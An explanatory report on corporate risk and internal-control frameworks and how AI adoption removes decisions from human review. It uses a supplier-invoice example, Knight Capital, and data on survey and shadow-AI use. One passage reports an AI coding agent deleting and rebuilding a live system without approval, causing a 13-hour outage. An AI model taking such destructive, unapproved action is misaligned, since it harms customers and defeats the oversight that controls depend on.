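# Corporate risk frameworks, their reliance on human judgement, and the controls that AI adoption requires

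## What are corporate risk frameworks made of?

Corporate risk management means identifying what could stop a company from reaching its aims, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and limiting the rest. Large companies do this through a risk framework, a standing system for identifying, assessing, limiting and reporting risks. Many build theirs from published models, and the two best-known American models come from the same organization. One covers internal control, meaning the checks within daily operations, and the other covers enterprise risk management, which starts with the choice of strategy. Both were developed when people did most of the deciding and checking in companies. Companies now hand parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI).

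Paying a supplier's invoice involves most parts of a corporate risk framework. Suppose a buyer in a manufacturer's purchasing department raises an $8,000 purchase order for pump parts. The warehouse records what arrives, and the supplier then sends its invoice. A clerk in accounts payable (the team that handles bills) compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, which accountants call a three-way match. The manager whose budget bears the cost approves it, the treasury team sends the money, and an accountant records the expense. But the supplier may bill twice, or bill for parts that never came. A fraudster may send a convincing invoice with a different bank account on it. An accountant may book the cost in the wrong month by mistake.

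### Internal control and enterprise risk management

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private initiative funded by five American associations of accountants, financial executives and internal auditors. It published its first internal control framework in 1992. The revised version, *Internal Control* (2013), defines internal control as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors, management, and other personnel", which gives reasonable assurance about operations, reporting and compliance objectives. COSO specifies reasonable rather than absolute assurance because it accepts that even a good system can fail. The invoice involves all three objectives. Paying it twice wastes money, booking it in the wrong month distorts the accounts, and paying a supplier under sanctions breaks the law.

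Enterprise risk management (ERM) is broader than internal control because it includes choosing a company's objectives as well as reaching them. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) describes it as "the culture, capabilities, and practices that organizations integrate with strategy-setting" and apply as they carry out the strategy. It includes two dangers that a list of threats to the existing plan would miss. A strategy may not fit the company's mission and values, and every strategy brings risks that a rejected alternative would not have brought. For the pump manufacturer, internal control covers whether this $8,000 invoice is genuine and correct. ERM also covers whether the company should depend on a single foreign supplier for its pumps. COSO's publications on internal control and ERM overlap, but neither replaces the other.

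The main alternative to COSO's version of ERM is ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2009 and revised in 2018. It is shorter and more general than COSO's version, which has much more on boards, strategy and performance targets. It contains guidelines rather than certifiable requirements. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes unexpected gains as well as losses. Its core is a cycle of setting the context, then identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and monitoring risks.

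*Managing New Technology* (Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata, 2022), a review of the research, reports that authors and regulators disagree about what ERM consists of. It cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who warned managers in 2007 against assuming that the label stands for one coherent set of practices. Two companies that both say they use ERM may share little beyond the vocabulary. Internal control is a stricter discipline, at least in the United States, because the law there requires part of it to be tested every year.

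### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to evaluate its internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote the detailed rules but did not make any single framework compulsory. According to a note on the rules by the law firm Perkins Coie, management must use a "recognized control framework" from a body that followed due process and took public comment. The SEC singled out COSO's framework. A framework must also be free of bias, allow consistent measurement, leave out no relevant factor, and bear on financial reporting, according to a note carried by the legal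 publisher FindLaw. The SEC also named Canadian and British frameworks, but an American company with an American auditor has little reason to pick one of those. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) established that an evaluation that follows the SEC's own guidance is one way to meet the duty.

The duty under section 404 covers only financial reporting, so it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to choose its suppliers wisely. It does cover the invoice, because payments to suppliers end up in the accounts. Management and the auditor both need evidence that the controls over those payments worked, so an approval that leaves no record is of little use to them.

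### The five components on one invoice

COSO divides internal control into five components, with 17 principles spread among them. Each has a counterpart in the manufacturer's invoice process.

| Component | What it covers | A control on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Integrity, lines of authority, competence, accountability | A written rule lets department managers approve up to $10,000 and sends anything larger to a director |
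| Risk assessment | What could defeat the objectives, including fraud and major change | Before the company starts to accept invoices by email, finance managers work out how a forged one could get through |
| Control activities | Actions that put management's decisions about risk into effect | The clerk completes the three-way match before the manager approves |
| Information and communication | The facts that people need for their part in control | The approver sees the order, the delivery record and the invoice on one screen |
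| Monitoring activities | Checks that all five components exist and still work | Each quarter, internal auditors repeat the match on a sample of paid invoices and report failures to the board |

The third row, which outsiders tend to think of as "the controls", depends on the other rows. A three-way match does little good if the clerk is afraid to hold up an invoice that a senior manager wants paid. That fear is part of the control environment, which in COSO's view affects the whole system.

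COSO's standard for an effective system requires every component to be "present and functioning" and all five to work together. "Present" refers to design, and "functioning" refers to practice. If company policy requires a match but the clerks skip it in the month-end rush, the control is present but not functioning. One major deficiency of this sort prevents management from calling the system effective, however good the other four components are.

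### Types of control, and the risk that remains

A control is a specific step that prevents, detects or corrects an error or abuse. Preventive controls, such as a payment system that blocks payment for an invoice without a match, act before the harm happens. Detective controls, such as a monthly search for invoices paid twice, find harm that has already happened. Corrective controls repair the harm, for example by recovering the duplicate payment and fixing the supplier record that allowed it.

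A preventive control slows down every invoice, including the thousands with nothing wrong, while a detective control does not delay valid invoices but finds problems after the money has been paid. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives preventive controls priority in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). When a sudden change makes some preventive controls unworkable, GAO suggests stronger or more frequent detective controls instead.

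Segregation of duties, the oldest preventive idea in the set, splits a task so that no single party can both start and approve it. GAO separates four duties: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets involved. In the manufacturer's case, the buyer who chose the supplier cannot approve the invoice, and the manager who approves it cannot send the money. A dishonest buyer who invents a supplier therefore needs at least one accomplice or careless colleague. Very small firms don't have enough staff for this, so COSO allows substitutes, such as having the owner read every bank statement. Segregation can fail when people collude or managers override the rules, and COSO lists both among the limits of internal control.

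No set of controls removes all the risk. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls operate, and residual risk is what remains after they have. Risk analysts typically multiply the probability of an event by the size of the gain or loss, as Toye Scott and colleagues note, and the same arithmetic works here. Say the manufacturer receives 20,000 invoices a year at an average of $5,000, and one in a hundred is a duplicate. (The figures are invented.)

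- Inherent risk: 200 duplicates × $5,000 = $1,000,000 a year.
- The three-way match blocks 90% of them. That leaves 20 duplicates, or $100,000.
- The monthly search finds half of the remaining 20, and the suppliers refund the money. Residual risk is 10 duplicates, or $50,000.

The last step assumes that the monthly search can find duplicates that the match missed. If both controls compare invoice numbers, and the missed duplicates have altered numbers, the search won't find them either and the residual risk stays at $100,000.

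Whether $50,000 is acceptable depends on the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Managers turn this broad appetite into tolerances, which are limits for particular objectives. A tolerance might be no more than $60,000 a year in duplicate payments. Managers add controls or change the process when a risk exceeds its limit, but may decide that another check would cost more than it saves when the risk is below it. The sources differ slightly on who sets the appetite. In COSO's ERM guidance, management proposes it and the board reviews, challenges and concurs. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), one of COSO's five sponsors, gives the decision to the board.

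### The three lines

COSO has acknowledged, in a paper on the division of risk work, that its internal control framework is "largely silent" on who has which duty. Companies usually assign these duties using the three lines model, which the IIA popularised.

The first line is the business, which owns the risks and runs the controls. The buyer, the warehouse staff and the approving manager belong to it, as does accounts payable, because the IIA counts back-office support as first-line work. Each control should have a control owner, a named person answerable for its design and operation. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, security and similar fields. They might write the rules for vetting new suppliers, track how many invoices fail the match, and press purchasing managers when the number rises. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the first two are doing their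 jobs and answers to the board.

In the 2020 version of the model, the IIA described the three lines as roles rather than a sequence of departments, and one team may hold both first- and second-line roles. Only the third line is outside management. Second-line staff support and challenge the business, but the IIA considers them part of management and never fully independent of it, even where the chief risk officer reports directly to the board, as the law requires at some regulated financial institutions.

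*The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by the risk-software vendor Protecht, traces the three lines model to at least 2003, when Britain's financial regulator observed that many firms already used "three lines of defence". The IIA published its version in 2013, dropped the word "defence" in 2020, and issued a new statement on 8 July 2026, which is now listed among its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), an accounting firm's summary, reports that the core structure is the same. Protecht agrees, but complains that a companion statement on ERM lets internal auditors take part in work that a second-line team would normally do. Protecht sells to risk departments, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the worry is fair because an auditor who helped to design the invoice controls is badly placed to judge them.

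### Three kinds of automation

Software has run parts of the invoice process for decades and is generally viewed favourably. According to GAO, automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This reasoning applies better to some kinds of automation than to others. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) distinguishes rule-based software, which it does not count as AI, from machine learning and from generative AI.

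Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer or manager writes in advance, such as "release the payment if the invoice, the order and the delivery record agree to within 2%". This group also includes software "bots" that click through screens as a clerk would. A faulty rule fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise, so one good test exposes the fault and one correction fixes it.

Predictive models come from machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data. A model might, for example, score each invoice for the likelihood of fraud. Such a model is wrong in some cases even when it works as its designers intended, and its error rate can rise unnoticed as suppliers and fraudsters change their habits. These errors are one source of model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Toye Scott and colleagues treat model risk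 as part of a company's operational risk.

Generative AI produces new text, code, images or other content. It can read an invoice in almost any layout and draft a note recommending approval. Its errors are hard to spot because they look like good work. For example, a well-written note may cite a discount that is not in the contract. The output also usually involves some randomness, so a second run on the same invoice may give a different answer.

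COSO counts AI agents as a form of generative AI. An agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human input. Given the right access, it could read the invoice, email the supplier about a discrepancy, update the bank details and release the payment. An early mistake affects every later step, and the payment may go out before anyone has checked it.

A single invoice can pass through several of these. Generative AI extracts the amount from the supplier's PDF, a predictive model scores the invoice for fraud, and a fixed rule releases the payment. If the first step misreads a delivery record for 80 parts as 800, and the supplier has billed for 800, the quantities match and the rule releases the payment. An auditor who tested only the rule would miss the error because the rule itself worked correctly.

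## Where do these frameworks rely on human judgement?

Corporate risk frameworks depend on human judgement at many points, although few rules say so outright. For example, a warehouse worker who has just unloaded 80 pump parts knows that 800 did not arrive. If software misreads the delivery record, that worker may be the only person who could stop the company from paying for 800, but nobody asks them. The frameworks' dependence on people like this shows mostly in their definitions and in the failures they warn about.

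### The wording of the frameworks

In its 2013 framework, COSO describes internal control as "effected by people" and warns against reducing it to manuals, systems and forms. It says an effective system "requires the use of judgment" as well as strict adherence to procedures. Managers judge how much control is enough, and auditors judge whether the controls work. People are the subject of all 17 of the framework's principles. Fifteen begin with "The organization", which a footnote defines as the board, management and other personnel, and the other two begin with the board and with management. Under two of the principles, a company should attract, develop and keep competent individuals and hold individuals accountable for their part in control.

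COSO's six limits on internal control are also mostly human failings. Four are faulty or biased judgement, simple mistakes, collusion and management override. The other two are unsuitable objectives and events outside the company. On judgement, COSO writes that business decisions "must be made with human judgment in the time available" and with the information at hand. The list has no obvious place for a model that gives a wrong answer while everyone around it works properly.

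COSO accepts both automated and manual control activities, so a company does not need a person to perform each check. But it assumes that people choose the checks, understand them and are accountable for them.

Auditors have to turn such wording into tests. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies, and *AS 2201* is its standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting. Under this standard, an auditor asks whether a control would work if "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence" operated it as prescribed, and then checks whether the person who performs it has both. If not, the control is deficient, however good its design. For example, a three-way match is deficient if a temporary clerk who can't read a delivery record performs it, even in a month when every match is correct. To decide how serious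 a deficiency is, the auditor considers what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs".

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report. They accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud by people with a significant role in them. Section 906 requires a second certification, with up to 20 years in prison for an officer who wilfully certifies a report that they know breaks the rules. Neither officer sees every invoice, so both rely on reports from their staff. Their certifications are therefore about as reliable as the judgement of the people who supplied those reports.

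ISO 31000 offers the weakest evidence for the assumption. Its 2018 edition includes human and cultural factors among its principles, because behaviour and culture affect every stage of risk management, and it warns that bias and differing perceptions can influence an analysis. These passages describe how people can help or harm risk management, but they don't require a person's approval for anything. The guidelines do say, however, that management should assign accountability for risks.

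### A supplier payment from request to audit

Auditors use a technique called a walkthrough, which is also good for finding the points where a process depends on people. As the PCAOB describes it, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin into the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the staff what they understand the procedure to require. The table applies the idea to the manufacturer's $8,000 order for pump parts and extends it to the outside audit.

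| Stage | Person | What the company expects |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | Ask why the plant needs 80 parts when it used 30 last year |
| Order | Buyer | Refuse a supplier that nobody has vetted |
| Delivery | Warehouse worker | Notice a short delivery or the wrong part |
| Matching | Accounts payable clerk | Notice a new bank account, and ask the supplier about it on a phone number already on file |
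| Approval | Department manager | Refuse an invoice that looks wrong, and answer for the ones that go through |
| Payment | Treasury staff | Refuse to send money without an approval |
| Recording | Accountant | Notice that a December delivery is about to land in January's costs |
| Internal audit | Internal auditor | Ask the clerk what happens when a match fails |
| Certification | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Answer for the controls in a signed statement |
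| Outside audit | External auditor | Ask staff how the process works, and refuse a clean opinion if it has a material weakness |

Written procedures cover only some of these acts. A rule may well require the clerk to phone the supplier about a new bank account. It is much less likely to require the buyer to question the quantity, or the warehouse worker to mention that the same crates seem to have come last week. When a company automates a stage, it probably loses the unwritten acts first, because the people who set up the software work from the written procedure.

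### Four roles in one person

The people in the table have four roles: they make judgements, slow things down, provide evidence and take the blame. Companies rarely separate these roles because one employee usually fills several.

When people use judgement, they weigh facts that no rule anticipated. For example, a manager who knows that the plant shut its pump line in March will question an April invoice for pump parts, even though the order, delivery record and invoice all match.

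People also work slowly, which limits how many records an error can affect before someone notices. None of these frameworks counts this as a control, and because nobody designed it as a safeguard, its removal doesn't need approval. Suppose the manufacturer tells a clerk to correct the payment terms of 3,000 suppliers, and the clerk misunderstands the instruction. At 100 records a day, 200 are wrong by the time a colleague notices on the second evening. Software making the same error could change all 3,000 within minutes.

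A person's work also supplies evidence. An approval leaves a signature and perhaps an email to the supplier, and an auditor can ask the approver what they remember. The PCAOB ranks the auditor's tests from weakest to strongest as asking, observing, inspecting documents and performing the control again, and it does not accept asking alone. Generative AI complicates the weakest and strongest of these tests, because its explanation of a decision may be just more generated text, and performing the control again may not reproduce the answer under audit. EY, which sells advice on such matters, argues that many organisations can control an AI system's final output but cannot consistently show how the system reached it.

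People take more care when they expect to be blamed for mistakes. A manager who would have to explain a bad payment to the finance director will read the invoice more carefully. Software has no job to lose, so the prospect of blame doesn't make it more careful. A company can make an employee accountable for the software, and some regulators hold senior managers personally accountable for what happens in their area. But someone who is accountable for 20,000 decisions they never saw has much less control over them than someone who made each one.

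A manager who approves everything the software recommends still leaves a record and still takes the blame, but no longer judges anything. This is hard for an auditor to detect, because the manager has the necessary authority and competence and the signature is on file. The auditor would see that the control had stopped working only by repeating the approval on an invoice that happened to have something wrong with it.

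### The warning from the Bank of England and the FCA

Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set up the AI Public-Private Forum in October 2020. Its 21 members, from business and academia, met for a year. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report*, published in February 2022, they wrote that AI's growing capacity for autonomous decisions could "limit or even potentially eliminate human judgement and oversight from key decisions". The report includes a disclaimer that the findings are the members' views and not the regulators'.

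The members also found that first-line teams often lack skills in model risk and validation, while second-line teams often lack data science. Because AI is more complex and opaque than older techniques, they thought that risk, compliance and audit staff had become less able to monitor and understand what the first line builds. That weakens "effective challenge", the bankers' term for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change a model. Closer work between the lines would spread the skills, but the members warned that it could erode the second line's independence when AI had made independent challenge more necessary. They also found that AI blurs accountability because it cuts across data governance, model risk and other existing functions. They preferred to have a central body set a firm's standards for AI, with each business area answering for the outputs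 of the models it uses.

In October 2022 the regulators adopted the warning in the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper issued jointly with the FCA. It repeats the phrase almost word for word, changing the members' "can" to "may" and dropping "key". A discussion paper asks questions and makes no rules, but this one acknowledges that the existing guidance on the "reasonable steps" senior managers must take to prevent breaches does not explicitly mention autonomous decision-making technology. Such technology was less widespread when the regulators issued the guidance.

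The law firm DLA Piper's *The human factor in artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that removing human oversight entirely would be hard to reconcile with British financial rules, which expect "real, living people" to play a part. It adds that any AI system without a human in the loop would probably fall below the regulators' expectations. This goes further than the discussion paper from the Bank of England and the FCA, which asked for oversight that makes effective use of people and acknowledged that some reviewers accept whatever the machine recommends.

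The Bank of England forum's warning that AI may limit human judgement is hard to dispute, but its warning that AI may eliminate it was still a forecast in 2022. The forum's members reported that most uses of AI in British finance still involved a person at some stage, and that lenders had not fully automated retail credit decisions.

### The case for extending existing frameworks

UK Finance (2023), a trade body for more than 300 banks and other financial firms, told the regulators that their existing framework was "broadly fit for purpose" for AI. It argued that AI mostly worsens risks that firms already manage, and that a separate layer of AI rules would duplicate banks' existing duties. Good rules, in its view, target outcomes whatever the technology. If a pattern of lending decisions discriminates against a group of customers, it does so whether an AI system, a simple scoring formula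 or a loan officer made them. UK Finance also expected regulators to grow more comfortable with opaque systems after enough testing and monitoring, as it said had happened in pharmaceuticals. The trade body has an obvious interest in fewer rules, but its argument about outcomes is a good one.

COSO has taken a similar approach. When companies began to use software bots for clerical work, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over RPA* (robotic process automation) applied its existing framework to them. In its 2026 guidance on generative AI, COSO again keeps the framework's five components, reasoning that they do not prescribe any particular technology.

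The defenders' best technical evidence comes from the American audit standard, which demands competence and authority from people but also has an established way to rely on automated controls instead. Like GAO, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on an individual, provided that the company also controls who can change its programs, who has access to them and how its computers run. Accountants call these safeguards IT general controls. If they work, and the automated control has not changed since the auditor last tested it, the auditor may rely on the old result without repeating the specific tests, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking.

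Members of the Bank of England forum took a middle position. They thought existing frameworks were a good starting point and that firms should adapt them where possible, but that some aspects of AI might need new ones. One proposal was to merge a bank's model risk and data management frameworks into a single framework for AI.

UK Finance conceded that regulators might eventually need guidance for opaque models, models that change by themselves while in use, and systems without a person directly in the loop. Generative AI is opaque, and AI agents work with little human input, so these exceptions cover much of what companies now want to automate and narrow the dispute considerably.

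### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Share trading is the strongest precedent for defenders of the existing approach, because software took over trading decisions at a speed no person could match. The SEC responded in 2010 with the market access rule. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks before each order goes out, and to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. In effect, the SEC relied on software to stop bad orders but kept a person accountable. People now exercise judgement when they set the limits rather than when each order is placed.

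Britain took the same approach. The Bank of England and the FCA point out that they already expect algorithmic trading to have a "kill switch", and that the FCA's certification regime for staff covers those who approve a trading algorithm or a change to one.

The market access rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's technicians had installed new order-routing code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a disused function. The new orders switched that function on, and it kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that earlier ones had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with unwanted positions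 of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

Knight's controls relied on people at several points and failed at each one. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The main tool for monitoring positions relied on someone watching a screen. It sent no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. When staff did react, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

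The Knight case supports defenders of these frameworks more than the size of the loss suggests. A second check on the installation would probably have caught the mistake, and an automatic capital limit would have contained the loss. The rule already required effective limits, and second checks are a long-established internal control. The case also shows the danger of partial automation, because Knight automated its trading but still relied partly on people to stop it, and they were far too slow.

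### Fixed behaviour and generative AI

Payment rules, clerical bots and Knight's old trading code all behave the same way until somebody changes the program or its settings. A proper test would therefore have exposed the fault in Knight's server whenever it was run. Benchmarking also depends on this consistency. The Bank of England and the FCA wrote in their discussion paper that traditional financial models usually have fixed parameters, while AI models can learn and alter theirs.

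Generative AI shares this property only in part. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially suitable for purchased software that the customer cannot modify. A company that rents a language model over the internet cannot modify it either, but the supplier can change it whenever it chooses. The manufacturer could make its results much more repeatable by insisting on one version of the model and reducing the randomness in its output.

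Repeatable behaviour can still be hard to test. A rule that allows a 2% difference between an order and an invoice has only a few conditions, so an auditor can test each one, but nobody can list every layout and phrasing that suppliers might use in an invoice. Even simple automated controls can fail on data that their designers did not expect. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes every amount in a file is positive, which stops working once someone posts a credit. A programmer can find that assumption by reading the code, whereas assumptions inside a language model are far harder to find.

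Clerks' work varies too, which is why auditors sample it. But auditors can also consider a clerk's training and authority and ask the clerk questions, and they can rely on a fixed rule to work the same way every time. A generative system that reads invoices offers little of either kind of assurance. This is a much stronger reason to change the tests than to discard the frameworks, because COSO's five components apply to such a system as well as they do to a clerk.

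The new tests would have to be statistical and would need large samples. If an auditor checks a random sample of 60 invoices that the system has read and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 1,000 of the manufacturer's 20,000 invoices a year. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 20 invoices a year, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 invoices without finding an error, and repeat the test when the supplier replaced the model.

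## How does widespread AI use take decisions out of human hands?

A person can review a decision only if they know about it and see it in time. As companies use AI more widely, more decisions miss the reviewer, often without anyone having chosen to remove the review. There may be too few reviewers, or they may be too slow. AI may also arrive without their knowledge, or make choices too small to need approval. (People also miss errors in decisions they do review, which is a separate problem.)

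### Business use of AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Census figures showing that the share of firms with 250 or more employees using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. The August figure for all US businesses was 22%. By early October it was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

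Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the U.S. Census Bureau has changed its survey question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI use in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of large firms said yes in September 2025. It then asked about use in any business function, and about 30% said yes by February 2026. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

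Other surveys produce much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. One reason for the gap is that the headline Census figure counts a three-person shop and a national retailer equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when larger employers count for more.

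AI use can be widespread but light. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

### Too many decisions for the reviewers

The pump manufacturer could easily have a person check every invoice. Its 20,000 invoices a year come to about 80 per working day, and at three minutes each that is four hours' work. An insurer or online retailer might instead have an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, on refunds or small claims for example. The same three-minute check would then take much longer:

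- 10,000 decisions × 3 minutes = 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours a day.
- 500 hours ÷ 8 hours per reviewer = 62.5, or about 63 full-time reviewers.

That leaves no time for breaks, holidays or difficult cases, and the number of reviewers has to double if the number of decisions doubles. A company that adopted AI to save labour is unlikely to hire 63 people to check its decisions. If it hires five, they can check 800 decisions properly and leave 9,200 unseen, or spend about 14 seconds on each of the 10,000.

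Most companies would probably ask the reviewers to check only doubtful cases. If the system flags 5% of its 10,000 daily decisions, four people can do the 25 hours of checking. But this works only if the bad decisions are among the 500 that the system flags. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute funded by the Australian government, warns that language models often misstate their confidence. The system would not flag a mistake that it had rated with high confidence, so no reviewer would see it.

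### Too fast for anyone to react

Even 63 reviewers cannot stop a decision that takes effect before they review it. A system that makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day makes about 21 a minute. If someone takes half an hour to notice a fault and another 15 minutes to find the right switch, the system will have made about 940 more decisions by then. A company can reverse a wrong refund and lose some goodwill, but it may not be able to retrieve a payment or restore deleted data.

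Requiring approval for each decision solves this but gives up the speed the company wanted. Companies therefore tend to let software act first while people monitor it, as Knight Capital did. Knight's losses grew over 45 minutes, but an AI agent can do serious damage with a single action.

In December 2025 Amazon used Kiro, its AI coding agent, to fix a defect in Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers their spending. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it without seeking approval or alerting an engineer. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected customers in mainland China. Amazon required two people to approve changes, but it had written that rule for human engineers and never extended it to agents.

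Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani object that this blames the engineer for something no human could have prevented. They are right that nobody could have stepped in once the deletion began, and no person decided to delete the system. But Amazon also has a point, since a person had decided what access to allow, and narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion.

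### AI inside software the company already has

Companies usually assess software when they buy it. Suppose the manufacturer vetted its accounting package four years ago, and the supplier now adds an AI feature in a routine update. The feature assigns a cost category to each invoice and recommends whether to approve the invoice. The manufacturer hasn't placed an order or started a project, so nothing prompts its risk staff to reassess the package. COSO's framework does require companies to assess major changes, but someone has to notice the change first.

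Reid and colleagues think the big office software suites matter more than their number suggests. As suppliers build agents into everyday tools, non-technical staff get access to them "by default". A company can also rent a complete agent from a specialist supplier without employing anyone who could build one or say where it is likely to fail.

Banks and other financial firms already depend heavily on outside AI. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 of them for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms considered highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. About a third of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI. Firms presumably bought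 most of these systems deliberately, but they may use more outside AI than they reported, because they can report only the AI they know about.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is AI that employees use without their company's approval or knowledge. Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer pastes a supplier's contract into a personal chatbot account and sends the summary to the department manager. The manager assumes that the buyer has read the contract. If the summary omits a penalty clause, the manager may approve a deal whose terms no one at the company has read. The company would have a record of the approval but not of the chatbot's use.

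American data suggest that many companies underestimate how much AI their staff use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 41% of individuals in one survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. The employment-weighted Census figure implies that only about 32% of employees worked at firms that reported using AI. The surveys used different samples and questions, and some firms may not count occasional chatbot use, so the gap is only a rough sign of AI use that companies don't know about.

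Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, on the largest survey of employees. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, of whom 58% intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 57% of employees admitted to hiding how they used it. Nearly half admitted to breaking company policy, and 66% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, according to TechInformed. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, so the findings are almost two years old.

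Newer surveys mostly come from software vendors:

- BlackFog, which sells data security software, surveyed 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States. IT Brief Australia's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 86% used AI for work at least weekly. Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* adds that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. Senior executives were more likely than junior staff to put speed before security.
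- PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT incidents, paid Wakefield Research to survey 250 Australian office staff at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to SMBtech's *Four In Ten Australian Workers Have Entered Customer Data Into Public AI*, 40% had put customer data into public AI tools. Technology Decisions' *Majority of office workers use AI at work despite policies* (2026) reports that 75% believed they understood how to use AI in their job better than the team in charge of it.
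- Salesforce, which sells AI agents, found that 56% of Australian workers who used AI at work used tools that their employer had not provided or approved. The finding appears in Salesforce's *AI is widespread in Australian workplaces but fragmentation is holding back impact*.

All three vendors benefit from alarm about unapproved AI or from demand for an approved replacement, so their figures may be too high. But employees who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it from a pollster, which could make the figures too low. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but it would be surprising if a large company had no shadow AI at all.

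### Choices too small for an approval limit

Companies usually base approval limits on the amount of money involved, like the manufacturer's $10,000 limit for department managers. But an AI agent makes many choices while completing a task, such as which supplier to list first or what to assume when a form has a gap, and none of these is a transaction that needs a signature.

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure airport or a class of travel. The agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, because that is usually true, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. No person chose the airport or the class, and the fare might well be within the limit for a trip.

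Small choices also add up. If an agent picks a delivery option that costs $30 more than necessary on each of the manufacturer's 20,000 orders a year, the company wastes $600,000 a year. That is ten times its tolerance for duplicate payments, but the extra $30 does not bring any single order near the approval limit. A buyer making the same choice by hand would probably question it within a week or so.

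Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812, as Medsker and Virmani recount. No employee had decided to offer those terms, and few companies would ask a manager to approve an answer worth C$812. But the same wrong answer to 10,000 passengers could cost more than C$8 million.

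### AI output that feeds other AI

An AI system's output often becomes another system's input. For example, a payment rule may rely on a delivery record that an AI system misread. If each step is right 98% of the time and no step corrects an earlier mistake, a chain of five steps is right about 90% of the time, and a chain of ten about 82%.

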